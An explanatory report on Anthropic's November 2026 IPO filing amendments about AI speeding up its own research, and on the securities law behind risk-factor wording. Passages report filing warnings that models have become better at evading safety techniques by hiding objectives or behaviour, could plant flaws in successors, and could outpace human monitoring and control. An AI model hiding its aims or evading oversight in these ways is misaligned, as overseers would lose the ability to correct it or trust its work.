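# What Anthropic's IPO filing said in November 2026 about AI speeding up the building of its successors

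## What is the filing, and what had Anthropic already said about AI building AI?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Former leaders of its rival OpenAI founded it in 2021, and it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before the sale, US law required it to publish a disclosure document that included a list of risks to investors. One entry concerned Anthropic's use of AI in its research, which could make its models improve faster than the safeguards around them. Anthropic rewrote this entry twice in the weeks before the sale. On 2 November it told investors that it might "imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November it said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

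### The offering and its paperwork

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Before a US offering, the company files a registration statement, normally on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, accounts and ownership for potential investors. The prospectus also contains the risk factors, which are passages describing what could make the investment go wrong.

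An S-1 is a draft that the public can read. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has blanks for the price and the number of shares, and a standard notice that the information "is not complete and may be changed". The company fills the blanks and revises the text by filing amendments on form S-1/A. It may not sell any shares until the registration statement takes effect. The regulator, the SEC, has a part in that step, but according to the cover it has neither approved the shares nor vouched for the accuracy of the prospectus. Once the company has set a price, it issues a final prospectus and sells the shares on the basis of that version.

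Anthropic went from a confidential draft to a priced IPO in less than six months. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which let the SEC's staff begin reviewing it before it was public. It filed the public S-1 on 26 October. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November, and the second amendment on 10 November. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gave a price range of $70 to $78. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and the same day Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, above the range. By then the second amendment had been public for eight days.

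Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. They were priced at $83 and opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and closed at just over $97, according to Stan's (2026) *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion and made this the largest IPO on record, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. Reports from that week put the proceeds at about $81 billion. Anthropic (2026) gave a figure of $93.5 billion when the sale closed on 20 November, because the banks running the sale had by then used their option to buy another 147 million shares.

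Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its charter gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic therefore had an unusual amount to explain about safety in its S-1, in addition to its finances.

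The threshold in the rewritten risk factor comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. The RSP is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from the company's models, and Anthropic can revise it. It names things a model might become able to do, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and links them to what Anthropic should do about the danger. One of these capability thresholds, the AI R&D threshold, concerns AI that can take over or greatly speed up AI research.

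### "When AI builds itself"

*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the worry behind that threshold to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and soon far surpass human intelligence. The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own, more capable successors, which then do the same.

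Anthropic had published its view well before the public S-1. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, appeared on 4 June 2026, three days after the confidential draft went to the SEC. It came from the Anthropic Institute, an in-house body that studies the effects of powerful AI. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark as saying that each new Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement".

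The essay formally defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". A laboratory where Claude writes nearly all the code while people choose the experiments does not meet that definition. "We are not there yet", Favaro and Clark wrote, adding that the outcome was not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions were ready for it. The word "fully" matters for reading the November amendments, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still directed it.

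Most of the essay presents evidence that such a speed-up had begun. Its best-known figure is that Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, but it gives two baselines for this. The introduction compares output per quarter with "2021-2025", while the body compares the typical engineer's daily output in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The 2024 comparison is safer to cite because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and already climbing in 2025, so an average that included 2025 would give a smaller multiple. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

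Favaro and Clark wrote that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated their output at about four times what it would have been without AI. Favaro and Clark thought that was somewhat too high as well, and cited findings by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

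Even a correct figure for coding would not apply to research as a whole. The essay invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the total gain. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If, for illustration, coding took half of a team's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would take 1/2 + 1/16, or nine sixteenths, of the time it used to, making it about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic had already run into one such limit, since its people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

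The essay also reports tests of research itself, and their results grow less conclusive as the work becomes more open-ended. In the narrowest test, which Anthropic repeats with every model it releases, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training runs, so the test mainly shows how much Claude improved from one year's model to the next.

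A second experiment left more to the AI. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

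Favaro and Clark thought that what AI still lacked most was the ability to choose what to do next, and the evidence is thinnest there. They took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone on a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's choice was better. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But these moments were picked because the human had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the human's move had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The models are improving, but these results are far from showing that Claude has better research judgment than the staff.

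From this, Anthropic sketched three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because new ideas, or chips and electricity, run short. Anthropic thought this unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while humans set directions and check results. Anthropic thought the world was probably heading there. The third is full recursive self-improvement, in which the pace depends on computing power and people mostly oversee the work. Anthropic was least certain how alignment, getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, would turn out in this third future. Small faults in today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

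Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and that they expected Anthropic to use it if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They thought a pause by one company alone would accomplish much less. Fortune (2026) put this more strongly than the essay did, reporting that the company was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development" just as it prepared to go public. Some readers also noticed the timing and the flattering picture of Claude. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school whom *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes, found in the essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". Both can be present, and an outsider can't easily separate them when Anthropic's figures are about itself.

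### How the October filing went over

When the public S-1 appeared on 26 October, the press focused on the risk factors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that they filled 93 of the document's 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put them at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing of Facebook's owner, Meta. Anthropic had warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Mills called the list the wildest in the history of IPOs.

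The October filing already listed AI research by AI among its risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic told investors that its models were writing "a large and growing share of our code" and doing more and more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that models acting against its intentions inside the company could undermine that work or plant flaws in the training of later models. Mills highlighted a related warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The November changes concerned how close Anthropic said it had come to AI building AI.

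In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who covers AI for a newsletter, complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic played the danger down to sound like a normal company. This conflicts less with the headlines than it seems to, because long lists of risks are common in IPO filings, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News. The length of a list is weak evidence of how seriously a company takes any one risk. Mowshowitz also read the S-1 as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic telling investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. In June, the company had said the world might want the option to delay recursive self-improvement.

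Coverage of the first amendment focused more on finances, because the amendment also contained the third-quarter accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, led with revenue of $17 billion and a return to an operating loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put "new AI safety text" at the end of the summary, after the revenue, the loss and the computing commitments.

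## What did the November amendments change in the text?

Both November amendments changed the same paragraph of the risk factors. Besides adding statements about the threshold, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice its own research speeding up until afterwards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article published two days after the second amendment, compares the three versions.

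| | 26 October | 2 November | 10 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing an acceleration | Anthropic "may not identify" one until afterwards | Adds that it has "in the past not identified" one | Admission stays |
| The AI R&D threshold | No statement that it is near | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it | Anthropic has "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |
| Stated basis | None | Internal estimates and expectations for future models | Expectations for future models and the overall rate of progress |
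| Current models | No statement | Anthropic has designated none as exceeding the threshold | Line removed |

Zinner's article lists a "Beacon Bot" as co-author, which is a reason to check its quotations against other reports. Two other reports match its quotations from the first amendment. Rijo quotes the same words about imminently meeting the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, translates the paragraph at length, including the admission and the line about current models. The wording of the second amendment comes from Zinner's article.

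### What was already there in October

The warning that capabilities could outrun safeguards was already in the original S-1, and Mills quoted it from there on 26 October. Some reports on the first amendment could give the impression that it was new. IT之家 included the warning in a paragraph that it described as added wording. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch report, announced "new Risk Factors" immediately before giving the same warning.

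The stated cause of the danger may have shifted a little. Mills linked the October sentence to the pressure to build the best models, while in the 2 November paragraph the cause is Anthropic's growing use of AI in its own research. But Mills was summarizing, and Mowshowitz noted that much of the S-1 repeats itself, so Anthropic may have used the same words in two places.

The October filing already mentioned recursive self-improvement. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese-language summary published the next day, counted nine risk factors on safety, six of them about AI itself, and named recursive self-improvement as one of the subjects. In November, Anthropic added the admission about the past and a judgment about how close the threshold was.

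### The first amendment: "may imminently meet"

A company usually files a first amendment either to answer comments from the SEC's staff or to update its accounts. Rijo classified this one, which also added the new safety language, as an accounts update.

The smaller of the two additions is arguably the more striking. In October, Anthropic had warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until after it had happened. In November it added that it had failed to do so in the past, which meant the problem was no longer hypothetical. IT之家 misread this as meaning that some new models had made leaps in ability that the staff had missed. The sentence is about the speed of Anthropic's research, not hidden abilities in a particular model.

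A company can miss an acceleration in its own work because much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", a phrase Zinner quotes from the 10 November version. Benchmark scores, for example, show faster progress only once the new models exist, when the research that produced those models is already over.

In the other addition, Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" the RSP's threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", roughly a doubling of the pace. It added, "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold", and was still assessing the data. Hunt pointed out that Anthropic had not given the specific evidence behind its expectation.

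### The second amendment: "we have met this threshold"

Eight days later, Anthropic replaced "may imminently meet" with a determination that it had met the threshold. The stated grounds changed much less. Both versions cite what Anthropic expected of future models, and the later one adds the company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic also wrote that it had not based the determination on what it had observed from current models.

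Anthropic removed the sentence about not having designated any current model, but the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, suggests that this was not because a current model had met the threshold. In the card, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner saw no contradiction between the card and the determination, because the card assesses a single model and the determination is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

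The second amendment is still tentative in places. Anthropic kept the statement that it was assessing the underlying data, said it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and promised further reports. It did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

It is also unclear what changed the company's mind in those eight days. METR published its review of Anthropic's evidence on 5 November, and Anthropic published the Mythos 5.2 system card on 9 November, but the dates alone do not show that either prompted the rewording. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report. In the system card, Anthropic had said only that it planned "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration".

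Anthropic may have changed the paragraph again in the third amendment, filed a week later, or in the final prospectus. The 10 November wording is therefore best cited by its date, not as the text on which Anthropic sold its shares.

### Supervision, visibility and "closing the loop"

In the first amendment, Anthropic also addressed the more extreme case, in which Claude builds new models by itself. According to Hunt, "if and when that becomes technically possible", the company did not expect to be able to do it safely without "meaningful human supervision or understanding". It was also considering an update to the RSP to keep humans in control of its frontier model development, but gave no date.

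In the first of these statements, Anthropic said it didn't expect to be able to do this safely, but it didn't promise never to do it. IT之家 translated the statement more firmly, as something Anthropic did not intend to do, and described it as a promise to keep people involved for the foreseeable future. The possible policy update would be closer to a commitment, but on 2 November Anthropic was only considering it.

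Anthropic also warned in the 10 November version that as Claude speeds up its work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where it may become difficult "for any individual or group of humans to understand and control" them. Anthropic had already raised this concern in the October filing, where Nolan found a warning that the company could lose visibility into its own operations as it relied more on Claude for work such as software engineering.

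Two October warnings help to explain how that could happen. Mills reported that the pace of autonomous work could exceed what human reviewers can monitor. Nolan reported that Anthropic's models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives or behavior, and that the company thought its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". More reviewers might help with the first problem, but they would help less with the second if the models' work looked fine.

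Anthropic was nevertheless aiming for more of this acceleration. Mowshowitz read the business plan in the October filing as "closing the loop", in which AI improves the research that produces the next AI. If he is right, the paragraph that Anthropic rewrote in November describes a danger in the company's main strategy rather than a side effect of how its engineers work. The plan is compatible with the statement on supervision only if people keep a real role in directing and checking work that Claude mostly carries out.

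### Did Anthropic announce recursive self-improvement?

Some of the coverage suggested that Anthropic had reached recursive self-improvement, or nearly had. IT之家's headline translates as "Anthropic warns: AI recursive self-improvement is close at hand", and the article said the company was about to develop models capable of it. Hunt wrote of an "RSI threshold" and explained recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the point where AI could begin accelerating its own development.

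By Hunt's definition, it was already happening, because Anthropic wrote in the second amendment that its use of AI "has already been accelerating our research and development". Favaro and Clark's definition requires full autonomy, which Anthropic did not claim in either amendment. In the first, it treated that possibility as still to come.

The threshold is a lower bar because Anthropic can meet it if the pace of progress doubles, even if people still choose the research directions and check the results. Under the RSP, Anthropic can also meet it with a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, but according to the system card, Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that. An accurate headline on 10 November would have been that Anthropic expected AI to about double the pace of progress and counted its threshold as met on that basis.

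## Why does it matter that the words stand in a risk factor?

Anthropic had already written about AI speeding up its research in essays and risk reports, where a mistake would have done little more than embarrass it. But investors who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement misleads them. Anthropic is therefore answerable for the rewritten paragraph's accuracy, though the paragraph doesn't oblige it to do anything about the danger.

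### What a risk factor has to contain

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make buying its shares speculative or risky (FindLaw, *(Item 105) Risk factors*). The company must explain concisely, in plain English, how each risk affects it or its shares. The rule discourages including risks that could apply to any company. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, as Anthropic's did at 93 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

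In securities law, an omitted fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this test in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021).

Because the test is about investors, a danger to the public belongs in the list only if it also threatens the company or its shares. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the scenarios "could adversely affect our reputation and brand, business, financial condition", and results. The list includes human extinction as a risk to the business because the form calls for risks to be described that way.

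Item 105 does not require a company to say how likely a risk is, and "may" can cover a chance of 1% or 90%. Nolan reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Anthropic gave no figure in the sentence on existential risk that ABC News quotes from the October filing. It wrote that "concerns have been raised", both inside and outside the company, about what sufficiently advanced AI could do without appropriate safeguards.

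A risk factor also does not commit a company to any conduct. Anthropic could describe the loss of human control over its research as a serious risk, carry on as before, and still comply fully with Item 105. But Anthropic must tell the truth in its risk factors, and the penalty for failing to do so can be large.

### Who pays if the text is wrong

That penalty comes mainly from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*. Buyers of the shares can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them or, in the first year or so, that they relied on the statement.

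Buyers can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the registration statement, and the banks that underwrote the sale. Directors and banks can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the text. The company has no such defense, so if a material statement in Anthropic's filing was false, Anthropic could not escape liability by showing that its staff had been careful.

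The statute also limits what buyers can recover. Someone who bought at the offer price of $83 and sold at $60 before suing could claim up to $23 a share. Someone who paid $97 on the first day of trading and also sold at $60 could claim no more than $23, because anything paid above the offer price doesn't count. If the shares were instead worth more than $83, anyone still holding them would have nothing to claim. The company also does not owe any part of the loss that it can prove had another cause, such as its computing bills.

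Section 11 is therefore a poor remedy for the danger the paragraph describes. It compensates shareholders only for the part of a fall in the share price that the misleading text caused. People who were hurt but owned no shares would have to seek compensation under other laws. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

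Section 11 applies to the text as it stood when the registration took effect, which for Anthropic was 18 November. Until then, Anthropic could correct a misleading sentence in the October version or the November amendments without being liable for it under Section 11. This gave the company and its lawyers a strong reason to recheck the wording in the last weeks before the sale. Buyers can sue up to one year after they discovered the problem, or should have, but no later than three years after the offering.

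### Why forecasts get less protection in an IPO

Companies can normally talk quite freely about the future. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, meaning projections, plans and the assumptions behind them. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, investors cannot win a private suit over such a statement if the company labeled it as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings with it, or if the investors cannot prove that the company's executives knew it was false.

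Anthropic could not use the safe harbor in its S-1, because the safe harbor covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC and also expressly excludes statements made in connection with an IPO. Rose writes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA’s Safe Harbor* that companies going public usually do not share projections at all because "the liability risk is too great".

This makes the 10 November determination unusual for an IPO filing, since Anthropic based it partly on what it expected of models it had not yet released. The determination is a statement about the company's technical future rather than a revenue forecast, but investors might well base a valuation on it.

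Anthropic still had some protection under "bespeaks caution", a judge-made doctrine that a prediction surrounded by enough specific warnings may not count as misleading. The law firm Venable, in *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), calls it an important line of defense where the statutory safe harbor is unavailable, if the company did not intend to deceive. The doctrine can protect a prediction, such as the warning that Anthropic "may lose visibility" into its own processes, but not a description of what has already happened, such as the admission that it had failed to notice an acceleration.

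It is a fact that Anthropic made the determination, but whether the pace of progress will double is a matter of judgment. The Supreme Court dealt with such opinions in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company whose registration statement said it believed its contracts were legal. The court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Anthropic would not be liable just because the doubling never came, but it could be if it had made the determination without serious analysis, or had analysis that contradicted it.

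### Risks that have already happened

The change from "may not identify" to "in the past not identified" matters because a line of court cases deals with this kind of wording.

The best-known case began with Google+, Google's former social network. In 2018 Google discovered a software bug that had exposed users' private data for three years, and an internal memo warned of the consequences if the bug became public. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had told investors in its last annual report that privacy problems could damage its reputation and results. In its next two quarterly reports, it wrote that its risk factors had not materially changed, and it did not mention the bug. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the bug that October, the share price fell, and shareholders sued.

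A lower court dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived much of it in 2021. The judges wrote that risk disclosures can mislead if they speak "entirely of as-yet-unrealized risks and contingencies" when some of those risks may already have occurred. Alphabet asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies need only describe future risks in their risk factors or must also disclose whether a risk had materialized before. The court declined to hear the appeal in March 2022 (Jim Hamilton's blog, 2022), and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

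Facebook likewise warned in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The SEC brought an enforcement action in 2019, and Facebook paid $100 million to settle it. *Hypothetical Risk Factors* (2021) treats that action as a forerunner of the Alphabet ruling. In the shareholders' suit, the Ninth Circuit went further in 2023, holding that Facebook's warning could be misleading even though nobody knew, when Facebook published it, how much the misuse would harm the business. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision and heard arguments, but it dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without ruling on it.

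The question is unsettled nationally. Companies argue that risk factors are about the future, so nobody reads "this could happen" as a promise that it never has. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, took roughly that view in a 2015 case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands. But Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rule applies.

Both rulings decided only that the shareholders' allegations were strong enough for the case to continue, not that the company had misled anyone. Both cases were brought under a different law, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires proof of intent or something close to it. Section 11 has the same rule about misleading omissions but doesn't require intent, which makes Anthropic's position harder.

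Law firms drew lessons from the Alphabet case. Cooley (2021) told companies to review their risk factors regularly. Morrison & Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* suggested a general disclaimer that describing a risk does not imply that it has never happened.

Anthropic's change on 2 November was more specific than that. If the company had already failed to notice an acceleration by 26 October, its original warning that it "may not identify" one had the fault the Ninth Circuit described, and the new wording corrected it. Under the Facebook decision, the original warning would have had this fault even if the missed acceleration had caused no harm.

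The October filing offers some further support. In a passage that ABC News quotes, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Its lawyers were evidently already using the "has happened and may happen again" form elsewhere, and a week later they changed the sentence about acceleration to match.

All of this is an inference about motive, since Anthropic has not said why it made the change. Someone at the company may have finished an analysis that week which showed for the first time that an acceleration had gone unnoticed. In that case, the paragraph changed because Anthropic had learned something new. A careful lawyer would have asked for the same words with or without such a finding.

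The same rule helps explain the second amendment. Once Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold, it could hardly keep telling investors that it "may imminently meet" it. But the law explains only why Anthropic disclosed the determination, not why it made one. The registration took effect eight days later, and Anthropic could have tried to put off the decision until after the sale if it had wanted to keep the matter out of its prospectus. Perhaps it decided when the evidence was ready. It may also have seen that a determination made a few weeks after the largest IPO on record would look as if it had been held back.

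### Caution, promotion or understatement?

People have read Anthropic's warnings as defensive lawyering, as advertising and as an attempt to make the danger sound smaller than it is.

The case for reading the words as lawyering starts with how companies generally write risk factors. SEC chairman Paul Atkins called them "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" in a February 2026 speech, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). He blamed a defensive habit of listing every hazard, even natural disasters, so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned. He wanted to narrow the requirement so that companies could focus on risks "more distinctive to their business", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026).

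That habit explains much of the length of Anthropic's list. In the comparison that Mills published, the quantum computing company Quantinuum came second with about 50,400 words, even though people don't generally see it as a danger to humanity. The habit explains the November paragraph less well, because a warning that a company has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy is far from boilerplate. It is the sort of distinctive risk that Atkins said he wanted to see more of.

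On the second reading, the warning is a sales pitch. IT之家 noted that sceptics regard an S-1 as part disclosure and part promotion, and might take talk of self-improving models as marketing. This view is plausible, because a company that cannot safely publish projections might find it convenient to tell investors, in the form of a warning, that its research is about to go twice as fast. In Mowshowitz's reading of the business plan, Anthropic wins by having AI improve AI, so the speedup it warns about would also be good news for investors.

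The placement of the determination counts against reading it as promotion. Anthropic put it deep in a very long list of risk factors, in an amendment, and Zinner found no announcement of it elsewhere. Anthropic also admitted that it had failed to notice its own acceleration, which is a strange thing to boast about. The law punishes exaggeration as well as concealment, so investors who bought shares because of an acceleration that Anthropic knew was not real could also sue. Nolan observed that the October warnings were consistent with what Anthropic and its staff had been saying for years, so the company had not invented the theme for the offering. That does not rule out promotion, because stating a sincere belief can also help the share price.

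Mowshowitz argued nearly the opposite, that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objected in particular that Anthropic mentioned existential risk in the passive voice and treated alignment mostly as a routine problem. The sentence that begins "Concerns have been raised" is indeed passive. In it, Anthropic tells investors that some people are worried, including some at Anthropic, but does not say how worried the company itself is. The chief executive's public estimate of 10% to 25% is much blunter.

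Mowshowitz wrote on 28 October, before either amendment. Anthropic then became more direct about the speed of research, stating its own conclusion in the 10 November version. Part of the complaint still applies, because readers could not tell how dangerous Anthropic thought the result would be.

Of the three explanations, legal caution best accounts for the words that changed in November. It is also compatible with Mowshowitz's criticism, since a lawyer who insists on precision about what has already happened will often prefer to be vague about what might happen. Promotion has the least direct evidence. None of the three shows whether the determination was correct, which depends on Anthropic's research data.

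### What the SEC's letters could add

SEC staff may have asked for some of the changes. They review a registration statement and send the company written comments, and the company replies in writing, often revising the text. They commonly ask a company to say whether a risk it describes as hypothetical has already occurred.

The SEC later publishes both sides of this correspondence, but its long-standing practice is to wait at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect. Counted from 18 November, excluding Thanksgiving, that makes 17 December 2026 the earliest date for Anthropic's letters. Until then, outsiders can only compare drafts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes how two analysts, Olga Usvyatsky and Francine McKenna, compared SpaceX's confidential draft with its public prospectus before the SEC had released any letters.

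If the regulator's staff asked about past accelerations in the letters, the admission of 2 November was at least partly a response to them. If the letters contain no such question, Anthropic probably made the change on its own initiative, though staff sometimes raise points by phone. The letters may also show whether the staff asked what the threshold meant or what evidence Anthropic had for being near it. Anthropic's replies to those questions could be more informative than the prospectus.

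Comparing the filing with those of other AI companies would also help, but there was little to compare it with. Anthropic was the first developer of the most advanced AI models to file for an IPO, according to PitchBook (2026), and OpenAI filed confidentially a week later, on 8 June. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) was still guessing in a satirical draft how the two companies' lawyers would handle the end of civilization.

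OpenAI's public prospectus would be a good test of whether securities law explains Anthropic's disclosure. OpenAI's safety policy also tracks AI self-improvement as a category of risk, so its lawyers face much the same drafting problem. If they use similar wording, Anthropic's paragraph will look more like something securities law would lead any company in this position to write. If OpenAI has seen a similar speed-up and doesn't mention it, Anthropic's disclosure will look more like a choice.

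## How does Anthropic's policy define the AI R&D threshold?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was in force when Anthropic filed the November amendments. The threshold in the risk factor is the last of four dangerous capabilities in the policy's table, "Automated R&D in key domains". It covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

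For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research. It thinks current systems are probably strongest in that field, and finds it easier to assess than the others. Fast progress in AI could also lead to the other dangers, because much better AI would help people design weapons.

### Two ways to meet the threshold

Anthropic can meet the threshold by replacement or by acceleration. Replacement means that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean no more than five times what those staff cost.

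This is a demanding standard because the models would have to be able to do the work of the whole research staff. Models that could do nine tenths of the work would fall short if people still had to decide which experiments to run, and in their June essay, Favaro and Clark identified that kind of judgment as what AI lacked most. But Anthropic could meet the standard without dismissing anyone, because it concerns what the models could do.

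Acceleration means a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably has to do with the automation of AI research. Anthropic sets these conditions for it:

- Anthropic observes or expects at least twice the baseline pace of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", meaning what AI can do overall rather than in any one skill.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity.
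- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The conditions require different amounts of evidence. Anthropic needs only a plausible case that AI is behind much of the doubling, and the policy sets no percentage for "substantial". Because the policy uses the word "expect", Anthropic can act on a forecast before any doubling has occurred. The last condition requires further acceleration to seem likely, not just plausible.

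That last condition separates a one-time gain from a feedback loop. If a new coding tool doubled the pace of research but progress then continued at that pace without speeding up further, Anthropic would not have met the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that the aim is to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which comes earlier than the full recursive self-improvement that Favaro and Clark defined.

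METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore calls it an "early warning threshold". Crossing it indicates more about where research is heading than about how dangerous current models are. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by 15 July, but still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

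The policy does not name a decisive test. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations it would use to decide whether it had passed a threshold. This leaves a gap in measuring the pace of AI progress, because two reasonable measures of overall capability could show different rates of improvement.

### What does Anthropic compare the pace with?

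To count as double, the pace must be twice each of two baselines. The first is the pace Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research. The second is the fastest pace Anthropic has observed without such contributions, sustained over at least three model generations so that one unusually good model cannot set the baseline by itself.

Anthropic can only estimate how fast research would progress without AI, because nobody can observe a 2026 in which researchers don't use it. The estimate also has to account for computing power, since buying much more of it would speed up progress even without AI's help. A larger computing budget therefore raises the baseline and makes the threshold harder to meet.

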